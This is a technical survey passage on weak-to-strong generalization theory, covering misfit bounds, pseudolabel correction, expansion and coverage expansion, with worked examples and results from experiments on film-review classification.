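So a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor should also be badly calibrated. But the bound cannot hold for every pair of models. Suppose the correct answer is yes for half of all inputs and the supervisor always gives yes a probability of 50%, which makes it perfectly calibrated. Suppose the student gives yes a probability of 51% whenever the answer is no and 49% whenever it is yes. The misfit is about 0.0002 and the bound allows a calibration error of 0.03, but the student's calibration error is 1.02, because the answer is never yes when it predicts 51%. Calibration groups inputs by predicted probability, so tiny changes in the predictions can regroup the inputs completely. The bound does hold if the student and the supervisor sort inputs into the same groups.

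In the experiments, longer training made the students better calibrated but less accurate. Their calibration improved because the small supervisors were well calibrated, so good calibration in a student is not evidence that it has corrected its supervisor's mistakes.

Misfit still limits the gain when the loss changes. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers a family of losses that compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities, including both directions of KL and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. For each loss, the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit.

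The choice of loss can still matter in practice. Yao and colleagues reversed between 10% and 40% of the weak labels and found that students trained with the Hellinger distance performed best, sometimes by 3 percentage points over the next-best loss. But they chose which labels to reverse without regard to which examples were difficult for the supervisor, so the result shows robustness to added noise and is little evidence of robustness to systematic errors.

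### Averaging over possible supervisors

The squared-loss inequality of Xu and colleagues, which averages over the supervisors that training might have produced, is one case of a theorem for all Bregman divergences. For KL and yes/no questions the theorem reads

E[KL(y, f)] ≤ E[KL(y, s)] − E[KL(f, s)] + ε₁,

where the averages now run over supervisors and students as well as inputs, and

ε₁ = √E[(y − f)²] × √E[(logit f − m)²].

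A given trained student could have had any of several supervisors, some more likely than others. The distribution over supervisors, given the student, is the *posterior*. For each input, m is the average of those supervisors' logits, weighted by the posterior, and μ is the probability whose logit is m. Xu and colleagues call μ the prediction of the "posterior mean teacher".

The proof splits errors into bias and variance, for one student and one input at a time:

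1. The average supervisor error is KL(y, μ) + V. The first term is the bias, and V, the average of KL(μ, s), measures how much the possible supervisors vary.
2. The average misfit splits in the same way, into KL(f, μ) + V.
3. Subtract the second from the first. V cancels, and the supervisor error minus the misfit equals KL(y, μ) − KL(f, μ).
4. If the student's prediction f equals μ, the right side is just KL(y, f), the student's error. The expected gain then equals the expected misfit exactly. If f differs from μ, the law of cosines adds a term that is at most ε₁.

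There is therefore a gain if the student predicts the posterior mean and the possible supervisors still vary. The gain is then V, and the student keeps all of the bias KL(y, μ).

Suppose two equally likely training runs produce supervisors that answer the same question with 0.9 and 0.2, the numbers from the two-input example. If the student answers 0.6 after either run, its answer doesn't reveal which supervisor it had, so the posterior mean is 0.6 and the gain is again 0.347. If it answers 0.88 after the first run and 0.22 after the second, its answer identifies the supervisor. The posterior mean is then that supervisor's own answer, and the student keeps nearly all of the supervisor's error.

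This explains the role of student size in their ridge regression example. The student has a fixed random layer, and training adjusts only the layer on top. The supervisor has d weights, each varying randomly with variance B, and provides n labels, with n smaller than d. As the student grows and the extra term vanishes, the expected misfit falls only to B(1 − n/d). The gain levels off at the same value, so enlarging an already large student does not increase it.

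The formula implies that collecting more weak labels reduces the gain, because the gain comes from random parts of the supervisor that the labels have not yet revealed. The gain is 0.75B with a quarter as many labels as supervisor weights, but only 0.1B with nine tenths as many. Xu and colleagues conjecture that large students also approach the posterior mean under cross-entropy.

Nobody can compute the posterior mean for a real language model, so as a substitute Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of a weak model on separate portions of the data and combined their predictions. Students trained on the combined labels had a lower test loss than students trained on one supervisor's labels, mostly because their variance was lower. But the bias was much larger than the variance in these experiments, and averaging over supervisors does not remove bias.

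They also tested *reverse cross-entropy*, which for yes/no questions is −f log s − (1 − f) log(1 − s). It equals KL(f, s) plus the entropy of the student's prediction, so it also penalizes uncertainty in that prediction. Whenever the supervisor's probability of yes is above one half, the loss keeps falling until the student's probability of yes reaches 1, which makes the loss insensitive to how confident the supervisor is. When Xu and colleagues moved all the weak labels extremely close to 50%, students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly got worse.

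The drawback is that reverse cross-entropy also removes justified doubt. In the two-input example, it would push the student's answer from 0.6 to 1, making the student's KL error infinite. The guarantee for reverse KL therefore does not extend to reverse cross-entropy.

On real preference data, reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs of models on helpfulness but for only one pair on harmlessness. A combined loss, which uses reverse cross-entropy only where the supervisor is unsure, beat ordinary cross-entropy in all 12 cases. The margin was under one percentage point in ten of them and at most 3.2 points.

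### Choosing a bound

The choice of bound depends first on the training loss, because a bound for reverse KL does not apply to a student trained in the ordinary way. In the table, c is the number of possible answers.

| Loss and source | Assumptions | What must be measured | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (Charikar and colleagues) | Convex class, realizability, exact fit | Misfit | Gain ≥ misfit |
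| Reverse KL (Mulgund and Pabbaraju) | Convex class, realizability, exact fit | Misfit KL(f, s) | Gain in KL ≥ misfit; nothing about accuracy |
| Reverse KL with k heads (Mulgund and Pabbaraju) | Realizability, near-exact fit, probabilities not too close to 0 | Misfit KL(f, s) | Gain ≥ misfit − O(√(c/k)) |
| Reverse KL with n weak labels (Yao and colleagues) | Convex class, exact fit to the sample | Misfit KL(f, s), and ε, which needs correct labels | Gain ≥ misfit − O(√ε) − O(1/√n), with high probability |
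| Ordinary KL (Yao and colleagues) | No probability below γ | Misfit KL(s, f) and γ | Error changes by at most C√misfit, in either direction |
| Other ratio-based losses (Yao and colleagues) | Probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 | Misfit under the same loss | Error changes by at most O(√misfit), in either direction |
| Any Bregman divergence (Xu and colleagues) | None on the student class; results averaged over random supervisors | Misfit and distance from the posterior mean over many supervisors, and the student's true error | Expected gain ≥ expected misfit − ε₁ |

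## Pseudolabel correction: when a student cannot keep its supervisor's mistakes

The misfit theorems guarantee no gain for a student that can reproduce all its supervisor's mistakes, as a large language model probably can. Another line of theory examines what other errors such a student would make if it reproduced a mistake. If a wrongly labelled input closely resembles many correctly labelled ones, a student that treats similar inputs alike can't copy the wrong label without also getting the similar inputs wrong. As a result, the student is right on some inputs that its supervisor labelled wrongly, which Lang and colleagues call *pseudolabel correction*.

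### Co-training and self-training

The idea is older than large language models. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) describes a way to classify university web pages with very few hand-labelled examples. Each page has two *views*, the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. A link that contains "my advisor", for instance, probably leads to a faculty member's home page. In *co-training*, a crude classifier labels many new pages using only the words in links to them, and a second classifier learns from those labels using only the words on the pages. The second classifier can then label pages for the first.

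Blum and Mitchell assumed that either view is enough to determine a page's class, and that within each class the two views are statistically independent. Independence solves the problem of fixed mistakes, because the words on a page give no clue about whether the link classifier got that page wrong. To a student that sees only those words, the mistakes look like random flips, and the formula for random label noise applies again. If the supervisor is wrong on a share α of each of two classes, then

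student's true error = (misfit − α)/(1 − 2α).

With α = 0.2, a misfit of 0.23 means a true error of 0.05, and a student with the lowest possible misfit, 0.2, makes no errors. Blum and Mitchell prove that under independence, unlabelled examples can raise even a slightly useful predictor to any desired accuracy, provided the right function is learnable from randomly flipped labels. They thought independence somewhat plausible, since different people write a page and the links to it, but added that such a strong theorem could also be evidence that the assumption is not so plausible.

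Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), replaced independence with a much weaker condition called *expansion*. Suppose the pages fall into clusters with similar text and the links into clusters with similar wording. Under independence, every link cluster in a class connects to every text cluster in that class. In one of their examples, each link cluster connects to only three text clusters. The basic idea of expansion is that labels can still spread through the whole class over several rounds, as long as no group of clusters is nearly cut off from the rest.

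However, their proof requires classifiers that are never "confident but wrong". In a rougher analysis without that requirement, they found that wrong labels spread along the same connections as right ones, so accuracy rises for some rounds and then falls. Weak supervisors are often confident and wrong, so a theory of weak-to-strong generalization has to allow for such mistakes.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, do allow for them. In *self-training*, a new model learns from the labels of an earlier model. Wei and colleagues assume that the earlier model mislabels less than a third of each class. They also assume that any set of inputs from one class, if it is no larger than the mislabelled share, has a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. Training penalizes the new model for disagreeing with the labels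 and for changing its answer when an input changes slightly. The model that does best on this combined objective satisfies

new model's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × earlier model's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

where c is the expansion factor and μ bounds the share of inputs whose correct label can change under such a slight alteration. If μ is negligible, an expansion factor of 5 halves the error, while a factor of 3 guarantees no improvement.

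The neighbours can be outside the training set. Wei and colleagues tested this by searching all the possible outputs of an image-generating network for correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images. They found close ones, although the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away.

Lang and colleagues adapted this approach to a student that differs from its supervisor. Their version requires expansion only for sets of inputs that the student class can generate, so the choice of class matters. Training needs no explicit penalty for inconsistent answers, and it doesn't require knowing the expansion factor in advance to set the objective's weights.

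### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

A *neighbourhood* N(x) is the set of inputs that count as similar to x. The relation must be symmetric, so if x is a neighbour of x′, then x′ is a neighbour of x. For text, N(x) can be the set of fluent paraphrases of x. Suppose a negative film review contains the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden". The supervisor's crude rule treats "incredible" as a sign of praise, so it wrongly labels the review positive. The rule labels the review correctly if "horrible" replaces "incredible", and the two versions are neighbours because they mean the same thing.

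A student is *robust* at x if it gives every neighbour of x the same label as x.

*Expansion* measures how well neighbourhoods connect two sets of inputs, A and B. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion on (A, B) if, for every subset U that makes up more than a share q of B,

share of A that has a neighbour in U > c × share of B that lies in U.

In the theorem below, B contains the inputs of one class that the supervisor labels correctly, and A contains those it labels wrongly. Suppose the supervisor labels 800 of 1,000 negative reviews correctly and 200 wrongly, and let c = 0.8 and q = 0.4. Any 400 of the correctly labelled reviews make up 50% of B, which is more than q. So more than 0.8 × 50% = 40% of the wrongly labelled reviews, or more than 80, must be paraphrases of reviews among those 400.

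Lang and colleagues require expansion only of certain sets, because requiring it of every possible subset would be too strict. Each function in the student class has one such set, which contains the correctly labelled inputs on which that function is both right and robust. This restriction also makes it possible to estimate expansion from a finite sample, as they did for movie reviews.

One possible source of such connections is inputs that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard one, which only the student can use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) argues that learning from these overlapping inputs leads to expansion and pseudolabel correction.

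### Why a wrong label is costly to copy

Suppose ten negative reviews are all paraphrases of one another, and the supervisor labels eight correctly and two wrongly. A robust student must give all ten the same label, so it disagrees with two weak labels if it answers "negative" and eight if it answers "positive". Training to match the weak labels therefore leads it to the correct answer, even though nothing in the data marks the two wrong labels as wrong. The student could match all ten weak labels only by giving different labels to paraphrases, which a robust student cannot do.

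Real neighbourhoods overlap instead of forming closed groups like this, so Wei and colleagues' general argument compares the size of a set of mistakes with the size of its correctly labelled neighbours. Let V be the inputs on which a robust student repeats its supervisor's wrong labels. The student agrees with the weak labels on V, but because it is robust, it must also give V's neighbours the same wrong answers. If V is large enough, the correctly labelled neighbours outweigh V itself, and the student disagrees with the weak labels on all of them. It then fits the weak labels worse than the true labels do. The best-fitting robust student can therefore repeat its supervisor's mistakes only on a small set.

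Lang and colleagues start instead from the inputs that the supervisor labelled correctly. A student that fits the weak labels fairly well must be right on most of these inputs. Where it is also robust, it must give the same correct answer to all neighbours in the class, including those the supervisor got wrong. Expansion then sets a minimum on how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student corrects.

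The change of direction makes the result apply more widely. Lang and colleagues restated the earlier result in their own terms and found that it requires expansion from wrong labels to right ones to exceed α/(1 − α), where α is the supervisor's error rate. Their version holds for any positive expansion c, although a small c gives only a weak guarantee. In the co-training case, the earlier result also covers only a student that fits the weak labels as well as any student could, which training on a finite sample cannot ensure.

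### The theorem, term by term

All quantities in the theorem refer to a single class, such as the negative reviews, and to the inputs in it that the supervisor has labelled. Let α be the share of these that the supervisor labels wrongly, and let ρ be the share at which the student is not robust. Then

student's true error ≤ misfit + α(1 − 3c/2) + (2α/(1 − 2α)) × ρ,

under three conditions:

1. The supervisor makes some mistakes but is wrong on less than half of the class, so 0 < α < 1/2.
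2. The sets on which students in the class are right and robust satisfy (c, q)-expansion from correctly to wrongly labelled inputs, with q < ¾(1 − 2α).
3. The student disagrees with the weak label, or is not robust, on a share of inputs no larger than (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

Unlike the misfit theorems, this one does not require a convex student class, realizability or an exact fit. It holds for any function in the student class that meets the third condition, however it was trained. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses training itself for one kind of network. The misfit is again the disagreement over the whole distribution, which one can estimate from held-out weak labels.

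In the squared-loss theorem a larger misfit meant a larger gain, but here it makes the bound worse. The reason is that, for a yes/no question, the misfit is made up of corrections and new mistakes, so

student's true error = misfit + α − 2αb,

where b is the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student corrects. For a given number of corrections, any further disagreement consists of new mistakes. The theorem is useful because it sets a minimum for b. The third condition ensures that the student is both right and robust on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled inputs, and expansion then forces it to correct at least ¾c of the mistakes. Setting b = ¾c gives the first two terms of the bound.

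The last term accounts for inputs where the student is not robust, since its answer on such an input is not reliable evidence of its answers on neighbouring inputs. The term's coefficient is small for an accurate supervisor but grows quickly with α, from 0.67 at α = 0.2 to 4 at α = 0.4 and 9 at α = 0.45.

Suppose now that α = 0.2, c = 0.8, the misfit is 0.15 and ρ = 0.02. The second condition requires q to be below 0.45. The third sets a limit of 0.32, and the student is at no more than 0.17. The bound is

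0.15 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) + 0.667 × 0.02 = 0.15 − 0.04 + 0.013 ≈ 0.123.

The student's error is therefore at most about 12%, compared with 20% for the supervisor. Without any expansion, the same misfit would only bound the error by 15% + 20% = 35%.

These four numbers are slightly inconsistent. Out of every 100 inputs, the supervisor labels 80 correctly, and the student is robust on at least 78 of those 80, or 97.5%. If the student is right on all 78, expansion implies that it corrects more than 0.8 × 97.5% = 78% of the supervisor's 20 mistakes, which is 15.6. But it disagrees with the supervisor on only 15 inputs. If it is wrong on some of the 78, expansion requires fewer corrections, but the total number of disagreements is even higher. If these were measured values, at least one would have to be slightly off, most likely c, which is the hardest to estimate.

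With a misfit of 0.16 the conflict disappears and the bound becomes 0.133. Lang and colleagues also prove a tighter version,

true error ≤ (misfit − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ)/(1 − 2c′α), with c′ = c/(1 − α + cα),

which gives 0.05 for the same student. If c = 1 and the student is robust everywhere, this is the co-training formula.

In this example, then, the misfit must be above 0.156, and the simpler theorem guarantees a gain if the misfit is below 0.227. Unlike the misfit, α and c can only be estimated with correct labels.

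### A student that fits the weak labels perfectly

A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a misfit of 0 and makes no corrections. Assuming that this student is still robust on 98% of inputs gives an error bound of −0.04 + 0.013, or about −0.027. Error cannot be negative, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

If the data expand, the copy violates the robustness assumption. If the copy were robust on more than a share q of the correctly labelled inputs, some neighbours of those inputs would be among the supervisor's mistakes, and the copy would have to label those neighbours correctly. But the copy repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes, so it can be robust on at most a share q of the correctly labelled inputs. In the example, q is below 0.45, so the copy fails to be robust on more than 55% of the 80 correctly labelled inputs, or more than 44 out of every 100 inputs.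 The third condition allows at most 32, so the theorem does not apply to the copy.

For example, the word-counting student that copies the rules about "incredible" and "horrible" changes its answer whenever a paraphrase swaps one word for the other.

The other possibility is that the copy is robust and the data do not expand. Suppose a supervisor takes every sarcastic review literally. A faithful paraphrase of a sarcastic review is usually sarcastic too, so the supervisor gets both wrong, and few of its mistakes are paraphrases of reviews it labels correctly. A student can then copy the mistakes and still treat paraphrases alike. Here c is close to 0, and the bound is no better than the misfit plus the supervisor's error.

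Both supervisors make systematic errors. Pseudolabel correction can remove the errors caused by the rule about "incredible", because a paraphrase can drop that word. But a paraphrase of a sarcastic review keeps its meaning, so correction cannot fix the misreading of sarcasm unless some other definition of neighbourhood connects sarcastic reviews to plain ones.

The theorem allows any symmetric definition of a neighbourhood. Larger neighbourhoods create more connections between correctly and incorrectly labelled inputs, but they also make it harder for the student to be robust. If they are large enough to include inputs with a different correct answer, even a perfect student is not robust there.

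### Robustness on average

Robustness at x, as defined so far, means that the student gives every neighbour of x the same label as x. Earlier theories of expansion required something similar, at least for most inputs. Ordinary training rarely produces such a student, because a long enough search can often find a small change to an input that alters a network's answer. Lang and colleagues point out that weak-to-strong generalization occurs without special training against such changes, so a theory that requires perfect robustness would leave most real cases unexplained.

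They therefore call a student *η-robust* at x if it gives a different label to at most a share η of x's neighbours. Every input may still have some neighbour that the student labels differently. This condition is easier to establish because it follows from average behaviour. If a random input and a random neighbour of it get different labels with probability γ, the student fails to be η-robust on at most a share γ/η of inputs. If 0.2% of random paraphrases change the student's answer and η = 0.1, that share is at most 2%, the value of ρ in the example. A developer can estimate γ by sampling paraphrases, without any correct labels.

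Weakening the requirement on the student means strengthening the one on the data. Suppose each correctly labelled review has 1,000 equally likely paraphrases, and the supervisor mislabels one of them. Ordinary expansion can still be large, because it counts every link. But a student could copy all of these mistakes and still be η-robust at every correctly labelled review, since its answer changes on only 0.1% of each review's neighbours.

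*Robust expansion* rules this out by ignoring connections with too little weight. The weight of a link between neighbours is the product of the two inputs' probabilities. For a set U, suppose we delete up to a share η of the total weight of U's links, choosing them to leave U connected to as little of A as possible. The share of A still connected to U must be more than c times the share of B that lies in U. In the example with 1,000 paraphrases, we can delete every link to a wrongly labelled review within this limit, so there is no robust expansion. Lang and colleagues prove that their theorem holds unchanged if robust expansion replaces ordinary expansion and ρ counts the inputs where the student is not η-robust.

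Suppose all inputs in a class are neighbours of one another and the supervisor is wrong on 20% of them. Ordinary expansion then holds with c = 1. With η = 0.1, the opponent can cut off half of the wrongly labelled inputs, so c falls to 0.5. With η = 0.2, it can cut off all of them. So η must be smaller than the supervisor's error rate, and the requirement is stricter for more accurate supervisors. If the supervisor is wrong on 2% of the class, η must be below 0.02. A student that changes its answer on 0.1% of random neighbours could then fail to be η-robust on about 5% of inputs.

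### When the supervisor is wrong about most of a class

The condition that α is below one half applies to each class separately, so a supervisor can violate it and still be very accurate overall. Suppose 5 of every 100 computer programs contain a hidden flaw, and the supervisor misses 3 of the 5 but labels the other 97 programs correctly. Its error rate is only 3%, but α is 0.6 for the flawed programs.

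Suppose a student labels the sound programs correctly and treats all flawed programs alike. Calling all five flawed programs "flawed" contradicts three weak labels, while calling them all "sound" contradicts only two, so training to match the weak labels favours "sound". The student then misses every flaw, and its error rate is 5%. The mechanism that removed the supervisor's mistakes when most labels were correct now removes its two correct labels on flawed programs.

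The theorem's formulas would also give a false error bound when α = 0.6 and c = 0.8. The limit in the third condition would be 0.46, and the student that misses every flaw has a misfit of 0.4 on this class, so it would meet that condition. The formula would then bound its error at 0.28, but its actual error is 1. The second condition rules this case out because it would require a negative q. When α is below one half, the third condition excludes a student that is consistently wrong about the whole class. With α = 0.2, such a student has a misfit of 0.8, above the limit of 0.32.

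Checking α for each class may still not be enough. The bound is an average over the class, so a supervisor could be right about most flawed programs and still miss nearly every flaw of one kind. Lang and colleagues allow a finer division of the inputs, as long as all inputs in a group have the same correct label. Their theorem can then apply to each kind of flaw separately, with its own α and c. This requires a developer to know in advance which kinds of flaw to look for and to have enough correct labels to estimate α for each.

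## Coverage expansion, and measuring expansion on real data

Pseudolabel correction concerns inputs the supervisor has labelled, but many supervisors leave most inputs unlabelled. A rule may not match an input, a person may decline to judge it, and developers often discard a model's less confident answers before training a student on the rest. Lang and colleagues call it *coverage expansion* when the student also does well on the inputs without weak labels.

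Inputs that the weak supervisor leaves unlabelled are a separate problem because training doesn't directly constrain the student's answers on them. Two students can match every weak label and still give opposite answers on the unlabelled inputs. Giving some training inputs more weight, a common remedy for unrepresentative data, doesn't help because it works only if every kind of input appears in training at least occasionally, and the unlabelled ones never do.

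Earlier theory did little to explain coverage expansion. Lang and colleagues show that one bound for rule-based labels counts every unlabelled input as an error, although random guessing between two classes would get about half of them right. Wei and colleagues' self-training bound can treat missing labels as wrong, but it then requires the supervisor to label at least two thirds of the inputs.

### Two students of the same rule

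The rule about "incredible" and "horrible" labels far fewer inputs than that. Lang and colleagues tested it on 50,000 IMDb film reviews, half of them positive, using 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Their version labels a review according to whichever of the two words occurs more often and gives no label if there is a tie. Since most reviews contain neither word, only 6% get a label.

They trained two linear students on these labels. One used a *bag of words* (a count of each word in the review), and the other used SentenceBERT's *embedding* of the review (a list of numbers representing it). The table gives each student's percent accuracy on the test reviews.

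| Reviews | Share of all reviews | Rule | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled | 4% | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Positive, labelled | 2% | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Negative, unlabelled | 46% | none | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Positive, unlabelled | 48% | none | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All | 100% | none | 50.1 | 81.8 |

The bag-of-words student exactly matches the rule's accuracy on labelled reviews. It classifies every other review as negative, so among the unlabelled reviews it gets only the negative ones right. The same kind of student reaches 84.9% when it trains on correct labels, so its features don't explain the errors. But training on the rule's labels doesn't reward it for learning more than the rule's two words.

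The SentenceBERT student reaches 81.8% overall after training on only about 1,500 weakly labeled reviews, nearly a fifth of them labeled incorrectly. It reaches 89.4% when trained on correct labels.

### A bound for inputs without labels

The second main theorem of Lang and colleagues explains how a student can do this. It again treats each class separately. The supervisor's error rate α and the misfit refer to the labelled inputs of the class, while ρ is now the share of its unlabelled inputs at which the student is not robust. Then

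student's error on unlabelled inputs ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) × ρ + max(q, (misfit − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))),

under four conditions:

1. As before, α lies between 0 and 1/2.
2. Sets of unlabelled inputs on which a student is robust and wrong satisfy (c, q)-expansion towards the correctly labelled inputs.
3. Sets of unlabelled inputs on which a student is robust and right satisfy (c, q)-expansion towards the wrongly labelled inputs.
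4. The misfit plus ρ is less than c(1 − q − α).

The theorem needs connections to wrong labels as well as correct ones, and the proof shows why. Suppose a student is robust everywhere, let q be 0, and let u be the share of unlabelled inputs it gets wrong.

1. The student gives the neighbours of those inputs the same wrong answer. By expansion, they include at least a share cu of the correctly labelled inputs, and the student disagrees with the weak label on each of them. This adds at least cu(1 − α) to the misfit.
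2. The student is right on the other unlabelled inputs, a share 1 − u, and so it is also right on their neighbours. These include at least a share c(1 − u) of the wrongly labelled inputs, which adds at least c(1 − u)α to the misfit.
3. The misfit is therefore at least cα + cu(1 − 2α). Solving for u gives the bound.

Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.2 and the student's misfit is 0.26. With c = 1, the third step becomes 0.26 ≥ 0.2 + 0.6u, so the student is wrong on at most 10% of the unlabelled inputs. This is the same as Blum and Mitchell's co-training formula. With c = 0.9, it becomes 0.26 ≥ 0.18 + 0.54u, and the bound rises to about 14.8%. With c = 0.5, the bound is 53%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

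Condition 3 lets us subtract the student's corrections of wrong labels from the misfit. Without it, all of the misfit might come from the student's own mistakes. Lang and colleagues prove a version that needs only the connections to correct labels. For a robust student with q = 0, its bound is misfit/(c(1 − α)). In the example, this is 32.5% at c = 1, more than three times the bound with Condition 3.

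### How to measure expansion

Expansion is harder to measure than misfit or robustness because it is a property of all the inputs that could occur, and a sample may contain no two neighbours. Among a few thousand film reviews, for instance, probably none is a paraphrase of another. Lang and colleagues propose a four-step procedure to measure it.

1. **Choose the neighbourhoods.** For the film reviews, the neighbours of a review are the paraphrases that a pretrained paraphrasing model can produce.
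2. **Build a neighbour oracle.** This is a function that takes an input from one set, A, and returns one of its neighbours in another set, B. Take the review that calls a film "an incredible burden", which the rule wrongly labels positive. A paraphrasing model that cannot use either of the rule's words turns this into "a burden", which has no label. GPT-4 then rewrites the phrase with the word "horrible", and the rule labels the result correctly.
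3. **Estimate c for one set.** Let U be a subset of B, such as the correctly labelled reviews that a given student also gets right. Count how often the oracle sends a review from A into U, and divide by the share of B that lies in U. If the oracle sends 78% of the wrongly labelled reviews into U, and U makes up 96% of the correctly labelled ones, the estimate is 0.78/0.96 ≈ 0.81.
4. **Search for the worst set.** Each function in the student class generates its own U. The expansion of the class is the smallest ratio over all the sets that make up more than a share q of B.

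The estimate in step 3 is cautious, because a review may have neighbours in U that the oracle doesn't return. The risk is that a finite sample makes some set look better connected than it is. Theorem 5.1 of Lang and colleagues limits this error for all the sets at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, no set's measured ratio exceeds its true ratio by more than roughly

√(V/n),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here n is the number of sampled inputs from A, and V is the *VC dimension* of the collection of sets, a standard measure of complexity. It is the largest number of inputs that the collection can split into "in" and "out" in every possible way. V stays manageable because the error bounds require expansion only of sets that the student class can generate.

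Even so, the guarantee is too weak for the film reviews. Each SentenceBERT embedding has 768 numbers, so the linear student class has a VC dimension of 769, but the test set contains only about 110 negative reviews that the rule labels wrongly. The square root of 769/110 is about 2.6, which is larger than c, since c is at most about 1. With enough data the theorem could certify the measured values, but it does not certify them here.

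The search in step 4 is also hard, because checking every subset exactly is *coNP-complete*. One badly connected set is enough to show that expansion fails, but there is no known efficient method for confirming that no such set exists. Lang and colleagues leave open whether the check is easier for the smaller collection of sets from a student class. Instead of searching exactly, they train the student five times, each time on a random 80% of the labelled training reviews, and take the smallest ratio among the five resulting sets.

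A search over five similar students can easily miss the worst set in the class, because a student with a different training length or a different penalty on large weights might generate a set with far fewer connections. The search therefore tends to overstate c, while the oracle tends to understate it, and the experiment does not show which effect is larger.

Once a student exists, the worst set in the class doesn't matter, because the proofs use only the sets that student generates. Finding those sets requires knowing where the student is right, and anyone who knows that can measure its error directly. Lang and colleagues therefore present the procedure as a test of their assumptions on real data, not as a tool for training or selecting students.

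### What the film reviews showed

On labelled reviews, the pseudolabel correction theorem predicted an improvement for one class but not the other. The misfit and the student's error are the worst values from the five training runs, and the bounds come from the tighter version of the theorem.

| Labelled reviews | Rule's error | Misfit | Measured c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
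| Negative | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the bound is less than half the rule's error, and the student improved on the rule. For positive reviews, the bound is above the rule's error, so the theorem does not guarantee correction. The student's average error on these reviews over the five runs was about two percentage points lower than the rule's, but its accuracy varied by more than that between runs, and in the worst run it was slightly less accurate than the rule.

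Together, the misfit and the two error rates imply that the student corrected about 86% of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but only 41% on positive ones. Out of every 100 labelled positive reviews, the student corrected about 13 or 14 wrong labels but made 15 or 16 new mistakes, leaving more errors than the rule had made.

On unlabelled reviews, Lang and colleagues measured expansion in both directions and used a version of the theorem that allows a different c for each:

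| Unlabelled reviews | c towards correct labels | c towards wrong labels | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Positive | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Both bounds are better than a coin toss. With the same measurements, using only connections to correct labels would give bounds of about 0.84 and 0.58, so the connections to wrong labels matter a great deal in practice.

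The experiment is encouraging, but it covers only one dataset, one rule and one kind of student. A bound above the rule's error also doesn't predict that correction will fail, so the match for positive reviews is weaker evidence than it looks. The close match for labelled negative reviews is doubtful too. The paper gives the worst error there over five runs as 4%, but its accuracy table implies an average error of 4.5%, and the worst error can't be lower than the average.

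Lang and colleagues also left out the robustness terms when calculating the bounds. This hardly matters for labelled negative reviews, where the bound would stay below the rule's error even if the student were non-robust on a quarter of them. It matters much more for unlabelled negative reviews, where c towards correct labels is just 0.16, so condition 4 holds only if the student is non-robust on at most about 2% of them.

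In addition, the oracle measures ordinary expansion, but a student that is robust only on average needs robust expansion. A paraphrase that GPT-4 writes to include a particular word may well be too rare to count towards robust expansion.

The comparison with the earlier theory is more favourable to the newer theorem. The restated result of Wei and colleagues requires expansion from wrong labels to correct ones above 0.12 for negative reviews, where the measured value is 0.17, so it can apply. For positive reviews the threshold is 0.49 and the measured value is 0.32, so it cannot. The newer theorem still gives a bound for positive reviews, but that bound does not guarantee a gain.

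The check depends on correct labels, which Lang and colleagues needed to find out where the rule and each student were right. To test whether a paraphrase kept its original class, they used a classifier that was also trained on correct labels and is wrong on 10.6% of reviews. A developer whose only labels come from a weak supervisor could not carry out any of these steps.

### Inputs with both an easy and a hard pattern

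In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala trace such connections to inputs that contain both an *easy* pattern and a *hard* one, which only the student can use. Suppose a positive review contains the word "incredible" and mentions that the reviewer stayed seated until the lights came on. The supervisor labels it correctly because of the word. From many reviews like this, the student can learn that staying seated is a good sign and then recognize a positive review that mentions it but doesn't contain "incredible".

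Inputs with both patterns are *overlap* inputs, and their share of the data is the *overlap density*. Inputs with only one pattern are *easy-only* or *hard-only*, and the analysis mostly ignores inputs with neither. The supervisor has a low error rate ε₁ on overlap and easy-only inputs and a much higher rate ε₂ on hard-only ones. The student can learn the hard pattern only from overlap inputs, however large the rest of the dataset is, because easy-only inputs lack the pattern and the labels on hard-only inputs are mostly noise.

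Shin and colleagues turn this into a theorem by applying the argument of Lang and colleagues to two particular groups. Within one class, the correctly labelled overlap inputs must satisfy (c, q)-expansion towards the wrongly labelled hard-only inputs. If the student's disagreement and lack of robustness on overlap inputs together affect at most a share 1 − q − ε₁ of them, then

student's error on hard-only inputs ≤ m + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − d − ρ).

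Here m is the misfit on hard-only inputs. Among correctly labelled overlap inputs, d is the share where the student disagrees with the weak label, and ρ is the share where the student is not robust.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 40% of hard-only inputs, c is 0.9, m is 0.36, d is 0.05 and the student is robust everywhere. The bound is 0.36 + 0.4 − 0.684, so the student is wrong on at most about 8% of hard-only inputs. With c = 0.5 the bound is 38%, barely below the supervisor's 40%. A companion result bounds the student's error on hard-only inputs without a label by the sum of two terms. The first is the student's misfit on overlap inputs divided by c(1 − ε₁), or q if q is larger. The second is the share of those unlabelled inputs at which the student is not robust.

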